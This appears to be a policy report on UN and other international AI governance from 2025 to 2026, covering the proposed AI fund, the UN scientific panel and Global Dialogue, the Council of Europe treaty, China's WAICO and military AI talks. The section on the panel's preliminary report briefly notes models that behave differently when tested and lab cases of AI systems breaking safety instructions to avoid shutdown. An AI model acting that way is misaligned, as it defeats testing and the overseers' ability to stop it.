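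The $3 billion is modest for the job. The UN counts 92 countries as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states, the groups most likely to qualify. An equal split among them would give each about $33 million.

Raising the money could still be difficult, because every contribution would be voluntary. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. The study compares this idea with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. The comparison is not very encouraging, because the airline charge took almost two decades to raise less than the fund's upper target, and the study itself distinguishes a donation from a tax.

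Other options include debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI, and bonds repaid from donors' future payments. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has used such bonds to spend money sooner, though donors must still provide it eventually.

The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks this part of the Compact as completed. The only milestone for this part was submitting the study, so the label doesn't show whether any country has received help.

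Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund, the top of the range, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN News reported in *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He described the sum as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. *The artificial intelligence we want*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), presents the fund as the third pillar of his AI strategy, beside the panel and the dialogue. The panel and dialogue exist, but Guterres was still referring to the fund as a proposal in July 2026, in remarks carried by GDN Online.

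The fund is also about to lose its main advocate. Guterres is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The next Secretary-General could take up the campaign, but is not obliged to give it the same priority.

### The new digital office

The experts' proposal for an AI office fared better, partly because the Secretary-General already had a technology envoy with a staff. At the start of 2025, the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, still headed by Amandeep Singh Gill.

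The office has a wider remit than the experts had in mind. Besides AI governance, it works on the Compact as a whole and on digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, so it has to divide its attention between AI and other subjects. It can bring agencies and governments together but has no power to direct their AI policies.

In September 2026 it launched a guided online tool to help governments write costed national AI strategies (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, 2026). The tool addresses one of the gaps Guterres identified in 2025, the lack of a strategy in many poor countries. Lesotho was the first country to use it, and began with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. It will still have to find the money to carry out its strategy.

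## What can the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue do?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who review research on AI for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all UN members can discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. Neither can set rules. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. By December 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and the Dialogue had met once. Both face a review in September 2027.

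### What the resolution allows the panel to do

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel one regular task, an annual report synthesising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can tell governments that tests for a certain danger are unreliable, but should not tell them to ban the systems concerned. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Military AI is outside the remit of both the panel and the Dialogue.

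Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. The process for choosing them has four steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, taking account of their expertise, the balance of regions and genders, and nominations from governments.
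4. The General Assembly appoints them.

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must keep their conflict-of-interest disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not name anyone to judge whether a conflict is serious enough to exclude a candidate, or require the UN to publish the disclosures.

The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They brief the Assembly on the panel's work and hear governments' views up to twice a year. Governments have no right to approve or edit the panel's report.

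### What the resolution allows the Dialogue to do

The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI;
- ways to make different countries' governance approaches compatible;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
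- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The meeting lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. The panel presents its report at the meeting. For each meeting, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The summary is the only document the meeting has to produce, and governments do not vote on it or sign it.

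Neither body received a new budget. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. For example, donors can pay for people from developing countries to travel to the meetings. The UN must disclose all contributions.

### What changed in the negotiations

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. They held two rounds of consultation with governments and one with other groups, and by the end of February 2025 they had a list of ideas, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). By July the talks had reached a fourth draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. Governments kept most of its wording but made a few important changes in the last weeks of the talks.

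| Issue | Elements paper, February 2025 | Fourth draft, July 2025 | Final text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the panel | Open nominations, with a selection committee in charge | Secretary-General recommends, Assembly appoints | The same, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees |
| Limits on membership | A general aim of balance | No more than two members with the same affiliation | No more than two with the same affiliation or nationality |
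| The panel's work | Assessments, early warnings, a watch on future trends, and research on capacity gaps | Synthesis of existing research | As in July |
| Staff | A secretariat within the UN for each body | Support from existing UN resources | As in July |
| Agreement among governments | "Non-binding outputs" from the Dialogue | A negotiated declaration on priorities | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

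The panel lost an explicit duty to give early warnings. This has mattered less than it might have, because plenty of existing research covers where AI is heading, and the panel used it in its first report.

The new wording on nominations reflects a dispute over the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and to give the panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final text, governments' nominees are considered but have no reserved seats, and governments can comment on the panel's work but not direct it.

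According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. They were also unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so they called on expertise from across the UN system. In practice that office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from staff of other agencies.

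The change to the declaration may prove the most important. Under the July draft, the diplomats leading the Compact's review would have negotiated a text that companies and civil society could also endorse. The final version gives the work to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, replaces "negotiations" with "consultations", and lets outside groups contribute to the declaration but not endorse it. The drafts do not show which governments asked for these changes.

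The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but kept its core priorities, such as capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the place of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

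### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the AI panel (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Earlier that day, the Assembly had filled two posts on a UN oversight body without a vote.

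The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass without asking for a vote.

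The complaint about regulation is wrong about the panel. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* says the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the resolution gives it no power to do so. The complaint is stronger against the Dialogue, because a search for common priorities could be a first step towards international rules. Even then, a treaty would bind only the states that accepted it.

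Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's call for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. China, speaking for itself, wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the panel. Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, and told the new members that their scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

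Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one person without voting against the other 39.

The panel's members come from 37 countries, and eight of them are from Africa. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most allowed under the late change to the resolution. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

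### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report for the Geneva meeting. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July and described it as preliminary, with a first comprehensive report to follow in 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) centres on an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until researchers are sure, they may miss the chance to prevent harm. The panel thinks the problem is serious because AI is improving faster than researchers' ability to measure it. Models now get almost perfect scores on many standard tests. Some have memorised the answers, and some can detect when they are being tested and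 behave differently. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

AI agents make this harder because they carry out long tasks without close supervision. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and it reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

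Other findings concern who builds AI and who can use it. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Companies developed 91 per cent of that year's notable models. Three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, and 15 per cent was in China.

The panel argues that access to a foreign model does not solve the problem for other countries, because they still cannot inspect or fully adapt it. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers design and test AI for only a small fraction of them. This can lead to dangerous errors, such as machine translation turning "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

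The panel also describes benefits of AI, and often the conditions they depend on. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. A country that bought the software but lacked such clinics would gain much less.

The panel reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only one age group, so the comparison is weaker than the panel suggests. Elsewhere the panel is careful about what researchers do not know, and draws no firm conclusion about AI's overall effect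 on jobs or productivity, or about how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But the panel comes close to making some in its report. It calls discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. It also suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund may help poorer countries. A government that already suspects the UN of wanting a larger role will notice these passages.

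### The Geneva meeting

The UN launched the Dialogue at a high-level meeting in New York in September 2025. Its first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then spent months consulting governments and other groups and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other kind of participant, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

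Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from people who chose to write in, so they are only a rough guide to wider opinion. Capacity-building and safety also overlap. If a country cannot test a model, or has too few trained officials to read someone else's test results, its lack of capacity is also a safety problem.

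The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, before and during the annual AI for Good summit of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. On either count, more than four in five UN members took part, a far larger share than at any earlier AI summit.

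The co-chairs grouped the seven topics into four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the gap between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. They invited governments and other participants to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains.

At the opening, Secretary-General Guterres proposed a pledge on children's safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the resolution excludes military AI. The EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Although the United States had voted against the panel, it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

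Speakers were divided on human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI that respects international human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention human rights. The countries did not split neatly by wealth, since Japan left the subject out and Uruguay, which had spoken for the G77 in February, raised it. The omissions are also weak evidence of opposition, because the speeches were short and all of these governments had accepted human rights as one of the Dialogue's topics. The scholars found more common ground on access to AI technology, and thought governments might make real commitments there.

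The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
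- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet because every country belongs to it.

Very few governments would object to any of these four areas of convergence, none of which contains a prohibition. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked the co-chairs for a summary that included prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative AI design and several military or weapons-related uses.

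### Is the panel independent?

Two days after the Geneva meeting opened, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's preliminary report does not establish how the panel understands, secures or demonstrates its independence. Oweke is concerned that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company, although governments on all sides had wanted to protect the panel from the industry.

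The panel responds in the report that its members have the legal status of UN experts on mission. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules on conduct apply to them. The three editors who helped draft the report took directions on its content from the panel, not from UN officials.

These rules deal with the simplest threat, somebody telling a member what to write. They do much less about a member who receives no instructions but whose salary, shares or future job prospects depend on an AI company. Disclosure is supposed to deal with that, but readers need to see the disclosures to judge them, and the statement in the report does not include any. The panel's account of its work also does not explain how members settled disagreements, which the United Kingdom had asked them to make public. The report is a "broad consensus", so no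 member has to agree with every point, but readers cannot tell which points were in dispute.

Excluding everyone from industry would also have had a drawback, because much of the knowledge about the most capable models is inside the companies that build them, as the panel itself complains. Four members out of 40 cannot control the report alone, and an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to have written some of its findings, such as those on concentrated power and on companies testing their own products. The content is therefore mildly reassuring, but published procedures and disclosures would be better evidence.

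The panel is more independent of governments than its best-known model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has worsened. The AI panel avoids both problems. But governments find it awkward to reject findings after approving a summary of them, and no government has accepted the AI panel's findings in that way.

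### Talk without decisions, and without much money

The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and its first meeting produced no commitments negotiated between governments. Its defenders reply that attendance is itself an achievement, because most countries had no part in the best-known earlier initiatives. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage is bringing all countries together on formally equal terms, with outside groups present. It concedes that this breadth also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

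Experts who met privately later in July to discuss the summer's events were similarly divided. Several saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. Both views seem right. A first meeting of more than 160 delegations was never likely to settle much, and governments had deliberately given it no text to negotiate. The criticism will be much harder to answer if the second meeting also produces only a list of statements that are easy to agree with.

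Funding is a more immediate weakness. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, and says the panel could not have done its work without them, so existing UN resources were not enough. Nine of the 21 people on the secretariat's list are rapporteurs from other UN bodies, such as UNESCO and the ITU.

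Holding the Dialogue alongside other meetings keeps it cheap, and a small budget gives opponents less to cut. Because donations are public, outsiders can see who is paying. But the panel relies on four named donors, and losing one or two could force it to do less. Cutbacks would matter most for the thematic briefs, its main way of keeping up with AI between annual reports. The panel plans briefs on the environment, children's safety and whether governance measures work, and it had begun publishing briefs by November 2026.

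### What has to happen in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

Their job is harder than that of the first co-chairs. As well as running the meeting and writing a summary, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", though they cannot force anyone to agree. The UN General Assembly did not specify how long or detailed these understandings should be, or whether governments must formally adopt them.

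A text on capacity-building and the protection of children looks achievable, since both had wide support in Geneva. Agreeing on institutions will be harder. The first co-chairs recorded that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Center suggests using the panel's findings to guide the consultations. That could help governments agree on what the problems are, though the disputes over human rights and the UN's role are mostly not about evidence.

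The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center dates to September 2027. Tanner and colleagues place the review alongside the May meeting, but the resolution assigns it to the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September. At that review, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue should continue. It could renew both mandates unchanged, strengthen or weaken either one, or end one body and keep the other.

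It could also decide nothing, and the resolution is unclear about what would happen then. Some of the experts who met in July understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover only one more meeting. The resolution partly supports this reading because it gives a time and place only for 2026 and 2027, but it also provides for the Dialogue to meet "annually" and sets no end date. A government that wanted the meetings to continue could argue that they need no renewal, although somebody would still have to arrange and pay for a third one.

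The United States cannot end either body with its own vote, and the February 2026 vote suggests that few governments would join it in trying. However, the 117 governments that voted for the panel's list of scientists would not necessarily support a more powerful Dialogue, and many may prefer a forum that requires little of them. The panel has more time than the Dialogue because its members' terms run until 11 February 2029, after which the Assembly would have to appoint their successors.

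## Which other venues grew up in the same years?

While diplomats in New York negotiated the UN panel and Dialogue, governments were building venues elsewhere. The Council of Europe finished a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024. China issued a set of principles in 2023 and in 2025 proposed an international organisation, which had 38 founding members by November 2026. Separate meetings dealt with military AI, which the UN's civilian texts exclude. As of autumn 2026, the Council of Europe treaty was not in force and the Chinese-led organisation had not begun work.

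### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it began studying whether an AI treaty was feasible, and in 2022 it started drafting one. According to the Council of Europe, all its members took part, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and six other non-members, including Australia, Israel and Uruguay. The drafters also worked with 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the organisation adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. It opened the convention for signature on 5 September.

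Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. The convention sets out principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, as well as more practical duties. For example, if a welfare office relies on an AI system to refuse someone a benefit, the applicant should be able to get enough information about the system to challenge the refusal, and should have an authority to complain to. People should also be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Governments must keep assessing the risks AI poses to rights and democracy, act to reduce them, and be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

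The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures that serve the convention's purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* contains three declarations on this choice. Norway and the EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them.

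A party therefore can't ignore private companies, but the second option leaves it much freedom. Even the EU's choice is less demanding in the short term than it looks. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and these are among the rules it would need to carry out the convention.

The convention also has large exemptions. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention probably would not apply to a company training a very capable model until the company tested the model on people or put it to use.

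By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch database. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe's list has the same names except for Albania, which signed in June 2026.

Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe meeting in Chișinău. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify it, at least three of them members. None of the EU's 27 states has signed separately, so the remaining ratifications will probably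 have to come from countries such as Norway, Moldova or the United Kingdom.

Until then, nobody can monitor how parties carry out the convention. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor them. It will be able to hold public hearings and make findings and recommendations, but not to fine a government or overrule a national court.

GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, points out that non-members can join the Council's conventions, so a regional organisation can write law with global reach. But so far no African state has signed the AI convention, and neither have six of the eleven non-member states that helped draft it. The wealthy democracies that did sign have still accepted a more specific text than any of the summit declarations, and a government that ratifies it is legally bound by it.

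### From a Chinese initiative to a founding agreement

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short statement of principles, with no members, meetings or staff. It calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security and to agree on governance through dialogue. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American-led restrictions. China (2025) submitted the text again two years after Xi's announcement, in a contribution to a UN commission on science and technology.

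The BRICS countries took up much of the same agenda at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. Their leaders' statement on AI governance gives the UN the central role and stresses national sovereignty and the needs of developing countries. It created no new body, but it showed that Brazil and India were willing to endorse priorities close to China's. Guey and colleagues gave the BRICS statement and China's planned organisation the same score for their emphasis on sovereignty and development over rights and safety.

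Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) less than three weeks after the Rio summit. He was speaking at the World AI Conference, an annual trade show and policy meeting in Shanghai, where he also presented a 13-point action plan. Xi promoted the proposed organisation again that autumn to leaders of Asian and Pacific economies.

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

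SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists these 37 signatories by region:

| Region | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
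| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

These 37 countries have about 40 per cent of the world's people, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. SESEC repeats a generous Chinese estimate that the countries cover nearly half the world's land and population. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, all BRICS members, were not among the 37. Georgia is the only one of the 37 that has also signed the Council of Europe's convention.

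### What the agreement settles

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Any state may apply to join. WAICO promises to follow the UN Charter and respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", but it is not part of the UN. This is a change from the 2023 initiative, in which China supported discussing an AI institution within the UN framework.

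WAICO has three priorities, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. It will help developing countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. It will also support the UN, including by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

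On 6 November 2026, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation now had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The spokesperson said that work remained to get the organisation running.

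Much of that work concerns who runs WAICO and who pays for it. In the summer, SESEC found that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership and governance. Guey and colleagues had written in June that nobody had defined who would pay or who would decide. The agreement has since partly settled who decides by creating the Council. But the foreign ministry mentioned no budget, membership fees or head of the Secretariat when it announced the signing.

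### An open door or a show?

Botswana's government newspaper, the Daily News, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Xi told the Shanghai conference China had founded WAICO to answer the call of the Global South. There is a good case for taking this offer seriously, because WAICO has no values test like GPAI's and its founding members include Indonesia, Kenya and Vietnam, whose companies appeared to be shut out of the G7's reporting scheme. All three will have a seat on WAICO's Council from the start if they ratify.

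The organisation's work is also closer to what many governments asked for in their submissions to the UN's Geneva meeting, which put capacity-building first. The UN has not found the money for its proposed Global Fund, whereas China has AI companies, engineers and open models that it could offer without waiting for other donors. A health ministry looking for a cheap system to read X-rays might benefit more from a working supplier platform than from another declaration.

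The case against WAICO is that its members have promised each other hardly anything. According to Sun and Zhou's Xinhua report, joining will not affect members' cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. That makes it easier to sign, but it also makes a signature poor evidence of commitment. Kazakhstan, for instance, joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. More than 140 governments sponsored China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, but so far only about a quarter as many have signed up to WAICO, which would do that work.

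SESEC raises a different worry, that an open structure for WAICO might lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. Most members have limited technical capacity, so if China supplies the models, the training and the test methods, they could end up following Chinese practice without any rule requiring it. This worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that WAICO is only a show, because an organisation that did nothing could not spread standards.

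The sceptics have the stronger case for now, since WAICO has no track record and has announced no funding. But it has a treaty, a headquarters and a decision-making body, which is more than China needed for a symbolic gesture and more than the summit series has acquired in three years. A published budget, with a list of what members can get from it, would be far better evidence of WAICO's substance than more signatures.

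### Why military AI has separate venues

The General Assembly limited both of its 2024 AI resolutions, and later the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, to AI "in the non-military domain". The Council of Europe's exemption for national defence has a similar effect.

These clauses divide AI by its use, although the underlying technology may be the same. The UN panel can report that AI agents do not reliably follow instructions, but it cannot assess what might happen if an army used such agents to choose targets. Governments had reason to accept this gap, because they guard military secrets closely and disagree about weapons far more than about training programmes. The Assembly adopted all its main civilian texts on AI without a vote, but has had to vote on its military ones.

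Since 2014, parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The talks don't cover most military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence, planning operations and managing supplies.

### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

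The REAIM summits on military AI, which the Netherlands started with South Korea's help, cover this wider range of uses. Like the civilian AI summits, they depend on volunteer hosts and produce non-binding texts.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

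The Hague text was a general call to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. In Seoul, governments went further and agreed that humans should remain in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Support then fell sharply at A Coruña in Spain, where neither of the two leading AI powers signed. Two weeks later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so they were still willing to support a text about AI skills and development, though not one about how armed forces should behave.

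The United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague. It opened a revised version to other countries that November. Endorsing states say they will review new weapons for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate the systems, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the United States left this out of the revised one.

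The Political Declaration is more practical than the REAIM texts because it describes what a defence ministry should do. Its endorsers first met near Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups to share methods. But the declaration requires no inspections or reporting, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. It therefore mainly helps the United States and its partners develop common habits, and can do little to reassure them about their rivals.

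### The General Assembly's military resolutions

The UN General Assembly is the only one of these military venues in which every state has a vote. Its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which Austria led in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India were among those voting against. A second resolution a year later set up consultations, held in New York in May 2025. Countries that had never joined the weapons convention could speak there, and no single government could block the meetings.

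The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI, the wider subject of the REAIM summits, to the UN General Assembly in 2024. On 24 December the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on the subject by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them.

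Some of the countries whose weapons matter most are missing from these large majorities. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the next resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly can continue the discussion without them, and after resolution 79/239 it planned informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Like the civilian Dialogue in the same city, those exchanges are open to every UN member and cannot make rules.

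## Which countries take part in which venues?

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none. Many of the 118 have since taken part in the New Delhi summit, WAICO or the UN's Global Dialogue. But a government that attends a meeting may still lack the staff to influence it.

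### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The seven initiatives were the OECD principles and the G20 principles, both of 2019, GPAI's ministerial declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty. The last column of the table shows how many of these each country joined.

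| Initiatives joined | Countries | Participations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
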